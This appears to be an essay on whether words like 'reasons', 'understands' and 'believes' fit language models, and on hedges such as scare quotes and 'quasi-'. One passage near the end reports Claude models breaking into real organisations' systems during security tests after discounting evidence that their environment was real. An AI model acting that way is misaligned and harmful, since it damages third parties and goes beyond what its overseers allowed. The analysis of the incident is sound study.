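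Reasoning also can't require judging that the premises support the conclusion before drawing it. Lewis Carroll explained why in an 1895 dialogue. A tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a third, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for a fourth premise linking all three to the conclusion, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to go from the premises to the conclusion without adding another premise. Taking premises to support a conclusion must therefore partly consist in a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as giving up the conclusion when a premise turns out to be false, and a machine could have that disposition.

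Chacón Sartori asks instead for a "basing relation", meaning that a system's actions should be based on the explanations it gives. In experiments on two technical tasks, language models recommended changes and explained why they should work. On one task, where little of what determined the results was visible, the changes worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations proved right. On the other, where more was visible, the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes worked.

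The second gap proves little, since a doctor can diagnose an illness correctly and be unable to cure it. The first is better evidence, because if a model's changes keep working when its stated reasons are wrong, something else is probably guiding it. But this evidence covers only two tasks, and a model might act on its stated reasons in others.

### Ten proofs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal version of Astra solved ten open mathematical problems. These results are the hardest case for anyone who thinks that models only imitate reasoning. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so a plausible style can't make an invalid proof pass. The system therefore got from premises to conclusions that follow from them, and its proofs are valid even if it produced them by imitation.

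The system couldn't have found the proofs by trying everything, which is another thing "only imitates reasoning" might mean. If a proof had just 100 steps, with ten candidates for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. The system must have been very good at choosing promising steps. It may also have discarded many failed attempts, as mathematicians do. Unreported failures on other problems would matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the system for the next one, but they wouldn't make these ten proofs any less valid.

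In a multiple-choice question, a model can settle on B and write the justification later, so it is reasonable to suspect that the written steps didn't produce the answer. That suspicion is much harder to maintain about an open problem, where the answer is the proof itself and the system had no existing proof to copy or work backwards from. Some of the system's chain of thought may have been irrelevant, as the maze networks' search records were. But whatever found the proof's steps must have been sensitive to which statements follow from which, whether it worked in the text, in the activations or through repeated checking. A deflationist who denies that this is reasoning, in the sense of steps producing a conclusion, has to say what is missing.

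Some disagreements remain even if everyone accepts this. One is about who did the reasoning. If a model proposes steps and a checker rejects the bad ones, the credit may belong to the combination. Another is how far the ability extends, since a system that proves new theorems might still lose track of the steps in a long, tedious puzzle. A third is how closely its methods resemble ours. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces an interview with Melanie Mitchell by asking whether a language model is "reasoning like humans, or just producing text that looks like reasoning". A system could also reason in a way that people don't, and Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms.

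The deepest disagreement is over whether the system accepted its theorems because it judged that the premises supported them. Lean's checker also goes through every step without error, and few people would say that it believes a theorem for a reason. Unlike the checker, the system found the proofs. To show that it also accepts the results, it would have to treat them somewhat as a mathematician does, by relying on them in later work, defending them against bad objections and giving them up if someone found a mistake in a definition. The published proofs give no evidence of whether it would do this.

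## What do "as if", "quasi-" and scare quotes commit a speaker to?

Someone writing about the ten proofs could say that OpenAI's system reasoned, "reasoned", quasi-reasoned, or merely simulated reasoning. A writer who chooses the last of these denies that the system reasoned, and this denial needs as much support as the claim that it did, even though it may sound just as cautious as the scare quotes or "quasi-".

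Suppose someone asks a model in December, "Is it too late to plant tulips?" The model answers that it isn't, as long as the ground hasn't frozen, and asks where the person lives. A friend watching says, "The model understood the question." The friend might take this back if the model gave the same answer to someone who asked whether it was too late to buy tulips for tonight's dinner, because that would suggest the model had only reacted to the word "tulips".

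The friend could also hedge the remark, and the hedges do different things:

| What the friend says | What the friend asserts | What stays open | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model understood the question." | It understood, by the friend's criterion | Which criterion, unless the friend explains | Failing the criterion, for instance by giving the same answer to a different question about tulips |
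| "It merely simulated understanding the question." (denies) | It behaved like someone who understood, but it didn't understand | What it lacked, unless the friend explains | Evidence that it did understand |
| "It quasi-understood the question." (suspends judgement) | Its behaviour makes sense if we interpret it as understanding | Whether it really understood | Behaviour that doesn't fit this interpretation |
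| "It understood the question in a functional sense." (weakens) | It used what the question was about to produce a suitable answer | Whether it had anything more, such as conscious experience | Evidence that what the question was about made no difference to the answer |
| "Let's pretend it understood the question." (pretends) | Nothing about the model's mind | Everything about the model's mind | Nothing, though an unsuitable answer would spoil the game |

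People often deny that a model understands when they only mean to be careful. But a denial requires a view about what understanding is and evidence that the model lacks it. Since the answer about tulips was good, the friend would need to know something about how the model produced it, or have a general argument like Searle's. Someone who is only unsure can say that the model may not have understood.

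Weakening a claim also differs from suspending judgement. If the friend says that the model understood in a functional sense, the friend is literally claiming a modest kind of understanding that people also have. Freire and colleagues accept that current systems support functional descriptions involving goals, memory and inference, and treat any stronger claim as a separate question about each capacity. But "functional" is useful only if the speaker says which function, because otherwise nothing the model did could show the claim to be false.

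"As if" is ambiguous. "She limped as if she had hurt her knee" is true of someone who has hurt her knee and of someone who is faking. Searle used "as-if intentionality" only for things that have no thoughts, so in his writing the phrase is a denial. Other writers use "as if" to avoid taking a position, and readers often can't tell which a writer means.

Scare quotes are more ambiguous, because they can express denial, doubt, loose usage or simply that other people use the word. Readers may also pay them little attention. In an experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people rated how far they agreed that an agent called Jarvis knew about some damage to the environment, "knew" about it, had information about it, or was aware of it. The choice of wording had a small effect, accounting for about 1.5% of the variation in ratings after setting aside the effects of the other factors (partial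 eta squared = 0.015). By the same measure, what the story implied about Jarvis's knowledge accounted for 58%.

### A program part called UNDERSTAND

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". He argued that these names would mislead many people, above all the programmers who chose them (recounted in LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*). He suggested that a programmer instead use a meaningless name such as G0034, then try to convince someone that G0034 carries out part of understanding.

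A program runs the same way whatever the programmer calls its parts, so a part's name is not evidence of what it does. But renaming a part from UNDERSTAND to G0034 doesn't show that the original name was wrong. The part might turn out to do what understanding requires, and the programmer would then have good reason to call it UNDERSTAND.

Current software has similar names. LaCroix and colleagues mention a setting called "enable_Thinking", which makes some models write longer and more elaborate responses. Under McDermott's rule, the setting would have a name like G0034, and a developer could report only that switching it on makes the model write more text and perhaps improves its answers. Deciding whether the extra text is thinking takes evidence, such as whether the answer changes when researchers alter a step.

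### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

McDermott criticised the names programmers gave their own code. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is more concerned with ordinary verbs, as when people say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed or that the mail server won't talk to the network. He considers this harmless, because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. He thinks language models are different because they are so convincing that people may forget the verbs are figurative.

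In his main example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew. But Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone else or argue with her about it. BOT can do none of this, because it only continues a text that begins with a hidden introduction describing a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI.

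Shanahan allows that a model may in some sense know which words usually follow which, but he distinguishes this from knowing facts. A model may know that "little" usually comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a fact that anyone could know. Likewise, it could know that "Burundi" usually comes after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is.

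The distinction is sound, but it doesn't follow that a model has only the first kind of knowledge. Shanahan wrote that the mechanisms inside a model can't in themselves be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. The Othello network suggests otherwise, at least for a board game, because it predicted moves by keeping a mostly accurate record of the discs.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), Shanahan explains that when he writes that models don't literally have beliefs, he is giving advice about words, in the spirit of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He means that "belief" isn't always the appropriate word for a model, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said what the model said. Many readers thought he was saying that models can't have beliefs because they are just next-token predictors, but his "not literally" doesn't deny anything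 about what models are. To disagree with him, one would have to show that the word is appropriate.

Shanahan thinks this depends on the system. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a language model by itself, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program. A chatbot at least does something, and he is happy to say in conversation that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". But it can't go over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. He thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally in situations like this, where someone finds something out and changes what they say and do. Systems that can process images, use tools or control a robot come closer to doing this. In 2022 he recommended as much caution about robots as about chatbots, but in 2024 he wrote that the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain such abilities.

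By this standard, it is more natural to speak of a coding agent's beliefs than of BOT's, because the agent changes its plan when a test fails. But Shanahan also bases his advice on what listeners will infer from such words, and he offers no evidence about that.

### Playing along with a chatbot

If talk of a chatbot's knowledge isn't literal, people may be pretending. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate and follows no conventions. Yet people gain knowledge from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou". Mallory explains this by saying that we make believe Siri is telling us something.

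He takes the details from Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is a real object that determines what the players should imagine. An actor can use a banana as Brutus's dagger, regardless of what the farmer who grew it intended. Similarly, we can use a chatbot's text as if it were speech, even if nobody meant anything by it. Some games of make-believe also help people learn about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the real town is.

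On this view, people who chat with a program needn't be confused about what it is. Mallory points out that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months before she asked him to leave her alone with it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, but she could have imagined that the program was listening while believing that it wasn't, just as a child can avoid stepping on a carpet that is "lava" without fearing that it will burn her. She may also have wanted privacy because Weizenbaum could have read what she typed.

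Other people clearly aren't pretending. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes Chalmers as saying he has received hundreds of emails from people who regard a language model as at least a colleague. They often name it and are often convinced it is conscious. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and claims only that delusion isn't the norm.

Most users probably don't feel that they are playing a game either. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) compares them with someone who tells a friend to look at Orion's belt without thinking about the fiction involved. It also considers whether users might make believe that a chatbot is apologising. This pretence would achieve less because, while Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso whether or not anyone really told us so, a customer who only pretends to receive an apology gets no regret and no promise to do better.

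Fictionalism doesn't explain why the game works so well. The audience learns nothing about daggers from the banana, whereas a model playing a knowledgeable gardener gives good advice about tulips. People who say the model understands are usually trying to describe whatever makes its answers good. Mallory can reply that we also learn from measuring instruments, which don't understand what they measure. But an instrument's readings are informative because of how it works, so we would still have to ask how the model works.

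### When the model plays a role

A model can also play a character, such as a medieval astronomer who says that the Sun goes round the Earth. If someone then says that the model believes this, they are describing the character. In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that we could use human terms more freely if we treated everything a chatbot says as role play, including what it says in its usual role as a helpful assistant.

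But someone playing a role can also have the abilities that go with it, just as a child who mimics her father's walk is really walking. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) credits Chalmers with sharpening the distinction between merely playing a role and realising it, and seeks a way to test for it in models. The paper also cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that further training can give a model beliefs that behave much like its other knowledge, although they are fragile if they contradict basic facts about the world. A belief that persists when the user changes the subject or asks the model to stop role-playing is a better candidate for realisation than one that disappears.

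Keeling and Street (2026) use "characters" for the person-like things that models simulate. They report that Jonathan Birch denies characters have minds, partly because several models may take turns producing a single conversation. On his view, a character is only something users project onto the text. Birch has to argue for this denial, which someone who merely calls the conversation role play does not have to do.

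### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers wants a way to discuss what models do without first deciding whether they have minds. As Congdon quotes him, a system has a quasi-belief that something is true if, based on its behaviour, it can be interpreted under an appropriate scheme as believing it. An interpretivist would define belief itself in exactly this way, but Chalmers doesn't claim that this definition is correct for belief. People who reject interpretivism can therefore agree with interpretivists that a model quasi-believes that Paris is in France.

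People have quasi-beliefs too, since their behaviour can also be interpreted this way. "Quasi-" therefore doesn't mean "not really". In the summary of a talk from May 2026, Chalmers calls language models "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more than that.

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon thinks this makes the term too weak to be interesting. It would also apply to ELIZA, which quasi-desired to know more about the people it talked to, although ELIZA and a current language model seem to differ in kind. He adds that sooner or later we have to find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

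Congdon is right that the prefix only postpones the question, but it is meant to, and many other questions don't depend on the answer. Suppose a coding agent keeps writing Windows commands on a computer that runs Linux. Saying that it quasi-believes it is using Windows explains all the failed commands at once and gives us a reason to tell it which system it is on. For this purpose, it makes no difference whether the belief is real. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the agent can be blamed or could be harmed. The prefix also doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the model on a new subject, because two systems could have the same quasi-beliefs so far and work very differently inside.

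Congdon also argues that a model can't have much of a psychology if asking it to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs. He prefers to say that models predict and steer. But a person playing a villain also says different things, and we don't conclude that the person has no beliefs. The objection would be stronger if the model's behaviour changed as easily without a request to act.

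Readers may also take "quasi-" as a denial. A writer can slide from "let's talk about the model's quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether the model has beliefs, to "models have only quasi-beliefs", which denies that it does, without giving a reason. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with "quasi-assertion". The philosopher Bernard Williams held that asserting something involves deciding to say what does or doesn't match your beliefs. If a model can't decide or believe, then by this definition it doesn't make assertions. But it doesn't follow that its statements pass on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from ours, and anyone who claims this needs a reason beyond the prefix "quasi-".

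### The charge of "glosslighting"

LaCroix and colleagues suspect that some writers benefit from this kind of ambiguity. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", for using a familiar word in a technical sense so that it still evokes its ordinary meaning. The speaker can then deny having meant the ordinary sense.

Their examples include the 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Someone who reads only the title will think that Wei and colleagues found reasoning, but the text says that producing a chain of thought leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning.'" If a critic objects, the researchers can point to the text, where reasoning amounts to writing intermediate steps before the answer.

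The word "agent" works similarly. In ordinary life, an agent has intentions and may deserve blame. In software, an agent can be a loop that generates text, calls other programs, stores the results and repeats until it meets some condition. LaCroix and colleagues quote Google's description of its agents as having "reasoning, planning, and memory" and some autonomy. They also note that such usage quickly becomes standard. It is now so common to say that models hallucinate that anyone who denies it has to explain what they mean.

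Glosslighting doesn't have to be deliberate. LaCroix and colleagues think it is enough that researchers could have foreseen how the public would read the word and could have chosen another. For the same reason, they don't accept scare quotes, caveats and footnotes as a remedy. They mention a 2025 paper with a footnote saying that terms such as "thought" and "metacognition" don't imply consciousness or equivalence with humans. The paper keeps using the terms, and most people who hear about its results will never see the footnote.

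The criticism of the 2022 title is fair. The title and the text can both be true if the title uses "reasoning" in a less demanding sense, but nothing in the title indicates this. "Writing out intermediate steps improves language models' answers" would have been accurate, though it would have attracted less attention.

The charge is much weaker as an argument about the models themselves, because a word can be good publicity and also true. LaCroix and colleagues object to "hallucination" partly because a model that invents a reference is only producing a statistically likely sequence of words. That is equally true when the model gives a correct reference, so the description leaves out what users most need to know, which is that the reference is invented. "Fabricated reference" would include this without suggesting that the model sees things. LaCroix and colleagues also admit that mental metaphors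 have been useful in science. Psychologists' ideas about reward and learning shaped algorithms that later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. They think such metaphors became risky when the public began reading AI researchers, because the public doesn't share the experts' assumptions. That is a plausible claim about readers, but it needs evidence from them.

### When hedging hides something

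A writer who always hedges can mislead people too. If someone put "reasoning" in scare quotes for a model that struggled with school arithmetic in 2022, and does the same for the system that solved ten open problems in 2026, readers will get no idea how much has changed. Writers also tend to hedge unevenly. They may write that a model "understood" one question and then, without quotation marks, that it misunderstood the next. But only something that can understand a question can misunderstand it, so both verbs need the hedge or neither does.

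Instead of hedging a mental word, a writer can sometimes test whether it is useful. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as the model's degree of belief, and check whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. For example, if a model's answers suggest that it considers rain 70% likely, it should accept a bet that is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 60%, and refuse one that requires 80%. If no single number fitted its choices, "belief" would be a poor description. They find that the description works well for highly capable models, and that in general more capable models are easier to predict in this way. This doesn't show that the models have beliefs in every sense, but a writer who refused to use the word would leave out a real regularity in their behavior.

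Mental words can matter most in reports of what went wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

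Someone who avoided mental words altogether could truthfully report that the models issued commands that reached real computers. But the same report would be true if there had been no sign that the computers were real, or if the models had recognised the danger and tried to hide what they did. These possibilities call for different remedies. Saying that a model discounted evidence means that the evidence was available to it but had too little influence on what it did. Researchers can test this by making the evidence more obvious and seeing whether the model stops. They can look for concealment by comparing what a model did with what it reported. Putting "discounted evidence" or "tried to hide" in scare quotes would make the assessment vaguer without making it safer.

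"Recklessly" is harder to defend because it suggests an attitude as well as a pattern of conduct. A reckless driver usually knows about a risk and doesn't care enough. The word may also distract from the people who connected the test to the internet. An investigator could keep it but explain that it means carrying on despite signs of danger, and describe the misconfiguration just as prominently.

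### How common are mental words?

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how often writers describe technology in human terms. The method removes the system's name from a sentence and uses a language model to estimate whether a word for a person or a thing would fit the gap better. "___ decided to ignore the instructions" gets a higher score than "We ran ___ on two computers". Scores rose steadily over 15 years of research papers and were highest for papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on.

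*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extended this work to newer papers. Among abstracts that mentioned large language models, the share with at least some human-like description rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

These studies measure style, not accuracy. A sentence can get a high score and still be true, and testing whether a person would fit the gap doesn't show whether the writer has defined the verb in a technical sense. The difference between papers and headlines supports the worry that words get repeated without their definitions, but it doesn't show that readers come away with false beliefs.

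### Does the wording change what readers think?

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people trust a product more when it is described in human terms. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such language. The team wrote two short descriptions of each of 16 invented products, such as a legal adviser and a self-driving lorry, one in human terms and one not. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one of each pair described in human terms, and chose which they would trust more.

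When people were thinking of their own use, they chose the product with the human-like description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times (51% against 49%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first of two studies, people did seem to prefer products described with words like "know" and "believe", choosing them 56.5% of the time. But when the researchers applied this kind of language to different products in the second study, the figure fell to 49.8%, so the products themselves may have caused the earlier preference. Participants often commented on what could go wrong. One said they would trust AI more to transport goods than people.

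Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and asked about more than trust. They analysed responses from 815 people in the United States, most of whom had read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

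Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if there is an effect with how probable they are if there isn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the texts about both technologies, the results favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the results favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one, about whether AI will match human teachers.

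To check whether half an hour of reading can change people's minds about AI, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 participants articles about catastrophic risks. These readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). So a single session could change some views, and what the text claimed seems to have mattered far more than whether it used human-like verbs.

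These results are evidence against the idea that a few mental verbs immediately make readers trust or fear AI more. They are weaker evidence against the view of LaCroix and colleagues, who are concerned with words people have heard for years. Someone who has often read that AI "thinks" won't forget this because one article avoids the word. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small for them to detect could matter if it influenced millions of people. But those who want to change how everyone writes about AI still need to show that such an effect exists.

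Neither experiment asked readers whether they thought the system understood anything. The experiments also didn't compare a plain mental verb with a hedged one, because the alternative descriptions avoided mental verbs. *Guilty Artificial Minds* comes closest to that comparison, and it suggests that people respond to "knew" in much the same way with or without quotation marks. A writer who wants readers to know that the model's understanding is in doubt should therefore say so explicitly.

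### Rules for describing a system

The following rules don't depend on any particular view about whether machines can understand:

1. Say which system you mean and what it did before you choose a verb. "The model with a search engine answered 90 of 100 questions about bulbs" is more informative than either "it understands gardening" or "it 'understands' gardening".
2. Replace the mental word with G0034 and see what evidence is left. If there isn't any, take the word out. If there is, report the evidence and keep the word if it helps.
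3. Write "it doesn't understand" only if you can say what is missing and how you know. If you are unsure, write that you are unsure.
4. If you use a word in a special sense, define it once, where most readers will see it, and then use it without quotation marks. Don't put it in a title or headline that readers will take in its ordinary sense.
5. Treat successes and failures alike. If a model can misunderstand, lie or ignore a warning, it can also understand, tell the truth or take notice of one, in the same sense of the words.
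6. When something has gone wrong, describe what the people responsible did as well as what the system did.

The friend watching the conversation about tulips could say, "It realised that the answer depends on whether the ground has frozen, but I haven't checked how it does with other plants." Someone who objects to "realised" can replace it with "took into account" and still keep everything the friend had evidence for.
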